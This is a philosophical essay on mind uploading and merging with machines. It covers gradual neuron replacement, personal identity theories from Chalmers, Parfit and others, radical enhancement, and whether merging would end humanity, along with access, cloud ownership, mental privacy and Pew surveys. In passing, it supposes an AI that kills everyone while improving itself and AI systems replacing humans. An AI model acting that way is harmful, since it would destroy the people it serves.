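Susan Schneider and Joseph Corabi argued in 2012 that gradual uploading fails as well. Chalmers quotes their claim that there would still be a "dramatic moment" when the computer assembles the data and the duplicate is born. He replies that they have misunderstood the procedure. The system is first 99 per cent biological and 1 per cent silicon, then 98 and 2, and so on, and it works at every stage. If the person moves to another place, the move happens one neuron at a time.

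Kurzweil's reply is convincing for devices that gradually take over the work of neurons. The objection still applies to devices that only record what neurons do so that a computer can later run the complete recording. He has at different times proposed nanobots that scan the brain and nanobots that join in its work, and only the second kind could provide the continuity he relies on.

Corabi and Schneider also argue that if gradual uploading preserves a stream of consciousness, surgeons could upload one person to two places at once, using two sets of devices. Chalmers doubts it. If the second set only keeps a record, it isn't part of the person's mind. If both sets drive the brain together, they form one mind with redundant parts. The two sets might later separate, but a surgeon could in principle also divide a biological brain, so the difficulty isn't unique to uploading.

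They also object that a person who uploads all at once might be in Australia at one moment and in the United States at the next, without passing through the places in between. Chalmers answers that universities can do this. Yale, for example, did not have to travel along the road to move to New Haven. This shows that some objects can move this way, but a university's trustees can decide where it is because it is partly a legal arrangement, whereas nobody can decide whose pain a patient will feel.

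### Can a person change too much?

Schneider's last argument applies even when nothing is copied. According to patternism, a person's essence is the way their senses, attention, reasoning and memory work together, and radical enhancement is supposed to change that. The more a merger achieves, the less of the original pattern may remain. Schneider warns that people who enhance themselves may "end their life in the process" without knowing it.

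Patternists have to allow a person's pattern to change gradually, because otherwise a child who learned to read would cease to exist. They then need to say how much change they allow. The British philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished *connectedness*, which is the number of direct mental links between two times, from *continuity*, which requires only a chain of overlapping links.

Suppose that 99 per cent of a man's memories, intentions and traits carry over from each month to the next. The share that survives after n months is then

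0.99^n.

If 99 per cent of a man's psychological connections carry over each month, 89 per cent are left after a year, 30 per cent after ten years and less than 1 per cent after forty. The chain never breaks, so he is the same man throughout by the test of continuity, but by the test of connectedness he is less and less the same man. If a merger changed him ten times as fast, so that only 90 per cent carried over each month, 28 per cent would be left after one year, roughly what ordinary life leaves after ten.

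Chalmers thinks a person survives even an overhaul of the whole mind, as long as each stage is reasonably continuous with the one before. If he is right, Schneider's warning applies to enhancements made too quickly or in overly large steps. If connectedness is what counts, both radical enhancement and growing old involve a gradual loss of oneself.

The kind of enhancement matters too. A woman who gains a perfect memory for names keeps every link to her past, but she may lose far more if an upgrade replaces the way she weighs reasons or makes her indifferent to her children. Kurzweil hopes that merging will let people redesign themselves to fit their values, but if an upgrade changes those values, it is unclear whether later changes should serve the old values or the new ones. Schneider is therefore right that an enhanced person might not be the original one, though she doesn't say at what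 point enhancement would make someone a different person, or show that Kurzweil's additions would reach that point.

### Chalmers's safest route

Chalmers calls gradual uploading the safest kind and is reasonably confident that people would survive it. He imagines that surgeons replace 1 per cent of a man's brain each month with a silicon circuit that does the same job. Losing 1 per cent surely doesn't turn him into somebody else, so he is the same man after each month as he was before it. If A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C, so the man with the silicon brain after 100 months is the same man who began.

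Anyone who denies that the man survives has to say in which month he died. If they name one, Chalmers divides that month's operation into ever smaller steps, as in his argument about consciousness, until the man's death depends on a single neuron. People lose neurons all the time, so if one neuron could make that difference, they might be dying without knowing it.

The argument resembles an ancient puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, yet after enough removals no heap is left. A critic can likewise say that the man dies by degrees. Chalmers finds this hard to accept, partly because ordinary turnover might then be killing everyone by degrees. His second argument doesn't depend on counting small steps. If the man stays awake, no single replacement interrupts his consciousness, so one stream of consciousness runs from the first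 operation to the last, which is very strong evidence that he remains the same person.

But the speed of the process creates a problem. *Survival, AI, and cognitive enhancement*, a University of Notre Dame lecture, compares three patients. Maria replaces her neurons one at a time and seems to survive. Caleb watches a machine build a synthetic copy of him, and he obviously couldn't swallow cyanide and expect to live on as the copy. Emily has a machine destroy her body and build a copy at once. She seems to be in Caleb's position, except that her original body is already gone. Yet if all of Maria's operations together took a fraction of a second, her treatment would look almost the same as Emily's. So these three claims can't all be true: Maria survives, Emily dies, and speed makes no difference.

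Speed probably matters, because neurons need about a millisecond to signal to one another. If a machine replaced a brain's 86 billion neurons over an hour, it would replace only about 24,000 in each millisecond, and every new part would exchange signals with old ones before those disappeared. If it replaced all of them within a tenth of a millisecond, no new part would have worked with an old one. Maria's slow treatment therefore keeps the same process running as its parts change, while Emily's ends that process and starts a new one.

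This gives Kurzweil a reason to treat gradual replacement differently from copying, but no sharp boundary, because a replacement that took two or three milliseconds would be a borderline case. Chalmers leans towards thinking he would survive even instant replacement, but he isn't sure and would hesitate to try it.

### Parfit and branching identity

Parfit thought that people who ask whether they will be identical to some future person are worrying about the wrong thing. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines that surgeons divide a patient's brain and put each half into a new body. Both people wake up with her memories and character. She can't be both of them, because they are two people, and there is no reason to say that she is one rather than the other, so she is neither. Yet if only one half had survived, most people would say that she had survived with it. The outcome can hardly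 be as bad as death just because the other half survived too.

Parfit concludes that psychological continuity and connectedness are what matter in survival. A person can have these relations to two later people, and connectedness can hold to a greater or lesser degree, so what matters can be present without identity. On this view, destroying a man's brain after copying it is not much like death. If the copy preserves his memories and character, and they have the right cause, he has lost little that he had reason to care about.

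Jake would probably not be persuaded as he boards the ship to the moon. Parfit could answer that Jake is afraid because he believes in a deep fact about which of the two is really him, and that there is no such fact. But Chalmers suspects that if there are no deep facts about survival, nobody has any special reason to care about their own future, whether biological or uploaded. He attributes a view of this kind to the psychologist Susan Blackmore, but says he finds it impossible to stop caring.

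Michael Cerullo proposed in 2015 that identity can branch. On his view, if a machine copies a man and leaves him alive, his consciousness continues in two streams, and both people are him. This fits our judgements about responsibility fairly well. If a murderer copied himself the day after the crime, it would be odd to let either man go free, since both remember planning it. But Cerullo has to give up the rule that one person can't become two, or change what he means by "the same person". Parfit can explain why both men seem guilty without making either change, because each man has the relation to the murderer that Parfit thinks matters.

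Branching would also cause practical disputes, such as which of the two men owns the house and is still married. Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human (‘Mind Uploading’)*, treat identity as partly a social construction, and courts could settle who gets the house. But a patient on the operating table could not learn from a court's ruling whether she will experience anything tomorrow.

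### One woman, two brains

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes imagined that someone replaced every plank of a ship while someone else built a second ship from the old planks, and asked which ship would be the original. A version of his puzzle shows how widely theories of personal identity differ on Kurzweil's preferred route to merging with machines.

A woman called Ruth replaces 1 per cent of her brain every month for 100 months. Each artificial part does what the old one did, and she goes on working and seeing her friends. The clinic freezes the parts it removes. After the last operation, surgeons reassemble them in a new body and revive the brain. Two women now believe they are Ruth. Their memories differ, because each frozen part stopped forming memories when it was removed. The parts were frozen for an average of 49.5 months, so the reassembled woman remembers her childhood well and the last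 eight years only in fragments.

| View | The woman with the artificial brain | The woman with the reassembled brain |
|---|---|---|
| Soul | Ruth, if the soul stayed with her | Ruth, if the soul followed the neurons |
| Same brain | Not Ruth | Probably Ruth, after an interruption |
| Same animal | Perhaps Ruth, since she kept the living body | Not Ruth |
| Psychological continuity | Qualifies | Qualifies less fully |
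| Closest continuer (Ruth is whoever is most closely related to her) | Ruth | Not Ruth, unless the other woman is already dead |
| Pattern alone | Ruth | Also Ruth, so far as her pattern matches |
| Pattern with an unbroken path | Ruth | Not Ruth |
| Branching identity | Ruth | Ruth |
| Parfit | Has nearly everything that matters | Has much of what matters |
| No lasting self | There is no lasting Ruth | There is no lasting Ruth |

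If Ruth is her brain, she may have stopped existing when it was taken apart and begun to exist again when the surgeons put it back together, like a watch that is dismantled and reassembled. If she needs more than half of her brain to exist, she did not exist from month 50 on, although someone with her name and job came to work every day for another four years. If she is an animal, whether she survived depends largely on whether a living body can have an artificial brain as one of its parts, as it can have a pacemaker.

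Psychological continuity and pattern, taken alone, give both women some claim to be Ruth, so they need a further rule to avoid implying that one person is two. Closest-continuer theories supply one, but it has the odd result that whether the reassembled woman is Ruth depends on what happens to somebody else. She would be Ruth if the woman with the artificial brain died the day before the surgeons revived the reassembled woman, but not if that death came the day after.

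Judging identity by an unbroken path gives a clearer answer, and it is the one Kurzweil needs. The woman with the artificial brain was living Ruth's life in month 99, and nothing happened to her when surgeons in another room reassembled some old tissue. So if she was Ruth before the tissue was reassembled, she still is.

It also shows that Kurzweil can't decide who is Ruth by pattern alone. Someone who met the two women at the end would find one with a biological brain and one with an artificial brain, just as if a machine had scanned Ruth and built a copy. In the scanning case, Kurzweil says that the woman with the artificial brain is You 2. Here he has to say that the woman with the artificial brain is the original, and that the one with all of Ruth's neurons is the new person. He can say both only if a person's history counts as well as her pattern. A patternist who accepts that can defend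 gradual replacement, but can't promise that backups will make anyone immortal.

On every view in the table, replacing her brain gradually is at least as good for Ruth as having a machine copy and destroy it, and on some views it is better. Chalmers is therefore right to prefer the gradual route if someone has to upload. Gradual replacement would still kill Ruth if a person is her biological brain and the clinic throws the old parts away.

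Kurzweil's own plan is safer at first, because it adds an artificial neocortex and removes nothing. As long as Ruth's neurons live and her character stays much the same, nearly every theory implies that she survives. Her survival is harder to judge once her brain dies and the machine part keeps running. By then the machine might make up more than 99.9 per cent of her mind, and losing the rest could seem no worse than a small stroke. But if the computers had only added new layers, and her neurons still stored her childhood memories and her affection for her friends, the small part that died would contain most of what made her Ruth. To avoid that loss, she would have to move those memories and attachments into the machine while her brain was still using them.

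## Would merging end humanity?

Suppose everyone on Earth merged with machines, slowly enough that each person survived. Humanity might still have come to an end, in any of three senses:

- *No biological humans are left*, because everyone has uploaded or died.
- *No human values are left*, because nobody cares any longer about the things people care about now, such as friendship, children, music and fairness.
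- *Nobody of our kind is left*, because we would not accept those who remain as "us".

One of these can happen without the others.

| Possible future | Biological humans | Human values | Our kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some people merge and the rest live as before | Survive | Survive | Survives |
| Everyone uploads but loves the same people and laughs at the same jokes | Gone | Survive | Disputed |
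| Everyone keeps a biological brain, but implants remove love and curiosity | Survive | Gone | Disputed |
| Uploaded minds delete whatever makes them less productive | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| AI systems replace humans and carry on their culture | Gone | Survive in part | Disputed |

Critics of merging fear different losses. Agar worries mainly about values, Torres about the biological species, and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama about the shared human nature that he thinks equal rights depend on.

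### What enhancement could cost

Agar's wager about uploading is one of his objections to *radical enhancement*. *Thoughts about our species' future* (Agar, 2010) defines this as adjusting human abilities to levels that greatly exceed what is currently possible. Agar accepts moderate enhancement, such as a genetic change that lets someone run as fast as today's best athletes. Extending a mind millions-fold in the cloud would be radical by that definition.

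In *Humanity's End* (2010), Agar argues that some values are tied to being human. He writes that ways of living that members of one species rightly value "may lack value for the members of another species" (quoted in Blackford 2021, *Destiny and Desire*). Nick Bostrom expects posthumans to go on enjoying chess and quantum physics, but Agar sees no evidence for this. Bronstein (2010) agrees with Agar in *Book review*, noting that few humans enjoy picking lice out of each other's hair, though our close relatives the chimpanzees do.

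Something similar happens within a single life. Children enjoy noughts and crosses until they learn how to force a draw. A woman with a vastly enlarged mind might find chess, detective novels and her husband's stories just as predictable, and so lose interest in much of what she wanted the extra intelligence for.

She might not miss any of it. Agar argues that a large enough change also alters the standards people use to judge their lives. She could be delighted with a decision she had good reason to reject beforehand, so her later satisfaction would not show that she had chosen well.

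Agar also claims that radical enhancement would probably take people out of the human species. He defines a species as a population whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders, and he sees a good chance that enhanced people couldn't breed with unenhanced ones. Blackford replies that the barrier would be mostly psychological. People who never aged might prefer to marry one another, as rich people in Hollywood do, without becoming a separate species. A woman with an artificial neocortex could still have a baby with an unenhanced man, so she would still be human by Agar's definition. She would clearly stop being human under that definition only if she gave up her body.

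It is also unclear why leaving the species should matter morally. *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011) asks why people should not switch to a perspective from which posthuman life is valuable. Agar answers that boundaries between species are more likely to matter than boundaries between cultures. He also appeals to the *precautionary principle*, under which people should avoid anything with even a small chance of turning out terribly until its defenders show that it is safe.

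But people can use the precautionary principle to argue for or against merging. Anyone who applies it has to decide how bad a possible outcome must be to justify precautions, how strong the evidence must be, and which precautions to take. Musk could say that if unmerged humans run even a small risk of becoming a superintelligence's pets, the cautious choice is to merge.

Blackford's main objection is that human values need not include staying human. Many people resent ageing and forgetting, and would count escaping these limits as a success by their present standards. People also accept changes in their values all the time. Children, for example, look forward to growing up even though they sense that adults care about different things.

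Yet Blackford concedes that radical enhancement, unlike growing up, offers no examples to observe beforehand. Someone who wants to become a doctor or a parent can watch doctors and parents, but nobody can meet a person whose intelligence has increased a thousandfold. He therefore recommends moderate steps, with time to assess the results after each.

This is a sensible answer to Agar, who has identified a real loss that Kurzweil tends to ignore. The size of the loss depends on which attachments an enhancement weakens, and people could learn that from small enhancements. The method isn't perfect, because people will judge the tenth enhancement using values that the first nine have already changed.

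### Human nature and equal rights

Fukuyama chose transhumanism, the movement to free humans from their biological limits, for *Foreign Policy* magazine's collection on the world's most dangerous ideas. *Transhumanism* (Fukuyama, 2004) argues that equal rights rest on the belief that all humans share an essence that outweighs their differences in skin colour, beauty and intelligence. In his account, societies accepted only slowly and painfully that being human is enough to have equal rights. He asks what rights people will claim if some of them change that essence, and what rights they will have compared with those left behind.

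Fukuyama also thinks that human traits are linked. If we were never violent, we could not defend ourselves, and if we never felt jealousy, we would never feel love. Anyone who changes one trait will therefore change others, without being able to predict the result. He probably overstates this, since people differ greatly in jealousy and the least jealous do not seem to love the least. But an engineer who tried to remove jealousy could easily weaken affection too. The danger is greater for implants that alter emotions than for those that add memory.

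Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, replies that "dignity" can mean either moral status, the right to a basic level of respect, or excellence, which people have to different degrees. He thinks posthumans could have both. Granting them moral status would not take it from anyone else, just as nobody had to lose it when Western societies extended it to men without property, women and non-white people. A hunter-gatherer might already consider us posthuman, because we read, telephone one another and live three times as long, yet we have not lost our dignity.

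Dignity as excellence is harder to assess in advance. The philosopher Aurel Kolnai, who wrote about this kind of dignity, warned against the sort of posthuman world Bostrom imagines, and The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* criticizes Bostrom for neglecting those warnings. But Bostrom has a strong case on moral status. If a merged woman can suffer and make plans, it would be hard to justify treating her as a thing because of what her brain is made of.

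His answer to whether posthumans would respect *us* is weaker. He points out that the tallest 90 per cent of people could enslave the shortest 10 per cent but do not, because laws and institutions protect people of unequal ability. But tall people are no cleverer than short ones, and many have short relatives. Agar thinks the gap between posthumans and humans might be more like the one between humans and chimpanzees. For example, people with centuries of life to lose might see good reason to test medicines on people who have only decades.

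Bostrom separately considers the case of a few individuals so enhanced that they could take over the planet. He says their creators would have to make sure they had humane inclinations. He did not expect this case to arise soon, but the first people to expand their minds by a factor of millions might be in that position. His reassurance therefore applies much better to modest enhancement than to Kurzweil's proposal, unless so many people merge with machines at the same time that none of them can dominate the rest.

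### Would uploaded people be a new species?

Torres argues in *The Nation* (July 2026) that uploaded people would differ so much from us that we would classify them as a new species, "digital posthumans". They would have no bodies, would never age, and could share memories and personality traits so easily that individuals would blur into a hive mind. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* concludes that the successful merge Altman hoped for in 2017 would itself be the extinction of our species.

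If everyone uploaded, humanity would end by the biological definition. But a species could disappear without a disaster, as Latin did when its speakers gradually changed how they talked until they were speaking Italian, Spanish and French. If people uploaded willingly and survived, whether the end of *Homo sapiens* was a tragedy would depend on what they had lost by uploading.

The technology doesn't make a hive mind inevitable either. People who can share every memory may still keep most of them private, just as people with telephones don't tell everyone everything. But if individuals did merge into a single mind, uploading would not have let any of them survive.

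Torres also suspects that influential people in technology want the change for the whole species. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, recounts how an interviewer asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for a long time before saying yes, and then said he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. In October 2026, Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", as Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*

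Neither remark amounts to a plan to get rid of anyone. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, usefully distinguishes people who want AI to replace humanity from people who want posthumans to be transformed versions of ourselves. Torres thinks most of the second group still expect biological humans to give way to posthumans. That would be far more serious for those who refused to upload than for those who chose to.

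In *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as our children, built in our image and able to carry our culture further than we can. He thought we should give them every advantage and bow out when we could no longer contribute.

Moravec's comparison is somewhat persuasive. Parents do not regard being outlived by their children as the end of humanity, and adoptive parents pass on their language and stories without their genes. Today's language models are trained on vast amounts of human writing, so they have inherited more from us than the robots of 1988 had.

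But parents also hope that their children will be happy and kind. A machine could inherit our mathematics without our kindness, and might have no experiences at all. Children also don't normally need their parents to die early. If machines can be our descendants without containing any part of us, humanity could continue through them without brain implants, so Moravec's view doesn't give anyone a reason to merge.

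### Kurzweil's definition of a human

Kurzweil told Fortune that he defines humans as beings who expand how they think. By that definition, a person who merges with machines is only doing what humans have always done.

Taken literally, the definition is too wide. An AI system that improved its own thinking every week would count as human. So would a merged being that had forgotten the Earth and deleted its capacity for love, as long as it kept expanding. Even an AI that killed everyone and went on improving itself would continue humanity. The definition is also too narrow, because it seems to exclude an old man who is content with what he knows. Under this definition, humanity could end only by stagnating, so the definition can't reassure anyone who is afraid of being replaced.

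Kurzweil may mean only that expansion is typical of humans. This is much more plausible, but what is typical of a creature can also turn it into a different kind of creature, as when a caterpillar becomes a butterfly.

Bostrom's comparison with hunter-gatherers supports Kurzweil's case better, because people have gone through enormous changes since then and still fall in love and tell jokes. But Kurzweil wants to change the brain itself, whereas civilisation changed how people use it. A hunter-gatherer's baby who grew up in a modern city would become an ordinary modern adult.

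Kurzweil also presents expansion as humanity's purpose. Blackford criticises a similar idea in the work of Ted Chu, a transhumanist writer who holds that human happiness is not an end in itself and should serve the evolution of the cosmos. Blackford asks why anyone should adopt such a goal unless it serves something they already value. Someone who would rather be happy than help fill the universe with intelligence is not making a mistake.

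A narrower definition would be more useful to Kurzweil. He could say that merged people remain our kind as long as they remember human lives, care about particular people and still enjoy art and humour. He promises that merging will make people better at several of these things. With this definition, he could also say what would count as a failed merger.

### Could people refuse?

Bostrom wants people to consult their own consciences about enhancement, and opposes both broad bans and any single solution imposed from above. Fukuyama doubts that people would really be free to choose, asking, "If some move ahead, can anyone afford not to follow?"

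Suppose two lawyers compete for the same clients. Both dislike brain interfaces, so having one lowers a lawyer's score by 2 points. Taking the other's clients adds 5 points, and losing one's own subtracts 5. The table shows the first lawyer's score.

| | Her rival refuses | Her rival merges |
|---|---|---|
| She refuses | 0 | −5 |
| She merges | 3 | −2 |

Each lawyer does better by merging, whatever the other does, so both merge and end up 2 points worse off than if neither had. Nobody forced them, but a rule against interfaces would have helped them both. Sports ban doping partly for this reason. If the interfaces also made each lawyer's work worth 4 points more, both would gain from merging, although a lawyer who hated the idea would still feel pressure to do it.

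This pressure arises only if merging gives people a real advantage over using the same AI on a screen. Even then, refusing might not make anyone poor. Suppose merged people start with 1 per cent of the world's wealth and theirs grows by 10 per cent a year, while everyone else's grows by 2 per cent. After 61 years the merged would own half of all wealth, but the others would be more than three times as rich as before. They could buy more food and medicine, but would have more trouble competing for land and political influence, which are limited.

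Competition could also change the people who merge. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom explores how evolution might keep producing complex, intelligent beings while gradually eliminating every kind we care about. For example, an uploaded man who spends his evenings with friends might earn less than a copy of him that has deleted its wish for friends. The copy could then afford more computers and make more copies of itself, and after enough rounds the world might be full of busy minds that enjoy nothing.

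This is the most serious version of the fear that merging would end humanity, because it could happen without cruelty and without anyone wanting it. Bostrom argues that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to change which traits succeed. This is hard to reconcile with his defence of individual choice a year later, since individuals cannot preserve friendship by choosing it if everyone who does is outcompeted.

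The two positions are compatible if people choose freely within rules that limit competition. Most rich countries already limit working hours, partly so that employees who want time with their children don't lose their jobs to those willing to work longer. But a law in one country would do little to stop uploads from running on computers in another.

### Who would get access?

Torres expects very few people to be allowed to merge. Torres writes that the billionaires who run the technology industry live in gated communities, build bunkers, and will never let the masses join them in the cloud. Bronstein worries that the world's poor, many of whom cannot even protect themselves against malaria, would have no access to the technology and so no choice about whether to merge. Agar fears that a world in which only some people are radically enhanced could end in tyranny.

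"Never" is probably too strong, since companies usually earn more from millions of customers than from a few hundred. Kurzweil has long argued that only the rich can afford a new technology while it still works badly, and that by the time it works well it is cheap. If prices halve every year, a $1 million interface will cost less than $1,000 after ten years.

But if the machine part of a mind doubles in capacity every year, the first users' machine parts will have grown about a thousandfold in the same ten years. Latecomers could buy the newest version, as first-time phone buyers do today, but the first users would keep the property and positions they had acquired in the meantime. The price of brain surgery also doesn't halve every year, so Kurzweil's argument works better for computers than for implants.

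### Who would own the cloud part of a mind?

Torres also asks who will own the computers on which digital minds run. The question arises well before anyone uploads their mind. Suppose a man's artificial neocortex runs in a company's data centre and stores his memories of his daughter's childhood. If he loses his job and stops paying, the company could switch off part of his mind. It could also go bankrupt, or raise the price because it knows he can't easily leave.

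Something like this has already happened with a much simpler device. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2022 that the American company Second Sight had stopped supporting its retinal implants, which more than 350 blind people had received. This left users with obsolete hardware in their eyes and nobody to repair it. They lost some artificial vision, but someone who had merged with machines could lose memories and abilities they had come to think of as their own.

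Governments could require companies to let users move the machine part of their minds to a competitor, or to set money aside to keep that part running. Such rules would work best if companies' systems were interchangeable. That would be difficult if, as seems likely, each artificial neocortex has to adapt to its user's brain.

### Mental privacy

A company that runs part of someone's mind may also be able to read it. Nita Farahany, a Duke University professor who wrote a book on freedom of thought, told Forlini that what we think and feel is our "last space of true privacy". She expects companies, governments and doctors to be able to look into people's brains, and says companies could know which products we want before we do.

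This is likely to begin at work, among other places. An interface might help an employee type faster while also recording whether she is concentrating. If it could send signals to her brain, her employer might use it to nudge her attention towards her work. Farahany doubts that the public would tolerate punitive monitoring, but Forlini notes that people already accept new forms of tracking at work. An employee who objected might also find that her colleagues had agreed to the monitoring.

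Some governments have begun to protect brain data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete data a headset had collected from a former senator. In 2024, Colorado added neural data to the sensitive information its privacy law covers.

Laws of this kind rely heavily on consent, but consent would mean little from someone who needed the company's computers to think. A company can store an encrypted diary without being able to read it, but a computer that does part of a person's thinking normally has to decrypt the thoughts to work on them. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are much slower, so a merged person might have to choose between privacy and speed.

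### What the public wants

In a November 2021 Pew Research Center survey of 10,260 American adults, 78 per cent said they would not want a computer chip implanted in their brain to let them process information far more quickly and accurately. Fifty-six per cent thought widespread use of such chips would be a bad idea for society, 13 per cent thought it would be a good idea, and the rest were not sure. But about three quarters favoured using brain chips to help paralysed people move.

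In a Pew survey of 4,726 American adults published in 2016, 66 per cent said they would not want a chip to improve their abilities. The 2021 survey worded its question differently, so its higher figure doesn't prove that opposition had grown, but it isn't evidence that people were warming to the idea either. People might still change their minds once they know someone who has a chip and likes it, as Kurzweil thinks they did about phones.

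Most people in the 2021 survey also expected others to feel pressure to get a chip if chips became common. Surveys of this kind measure what people want, not what they would do once their competitors had chips. The two lawyers, for example, would have told Pew that they did not want a chip, even though they would both have ended up with one.
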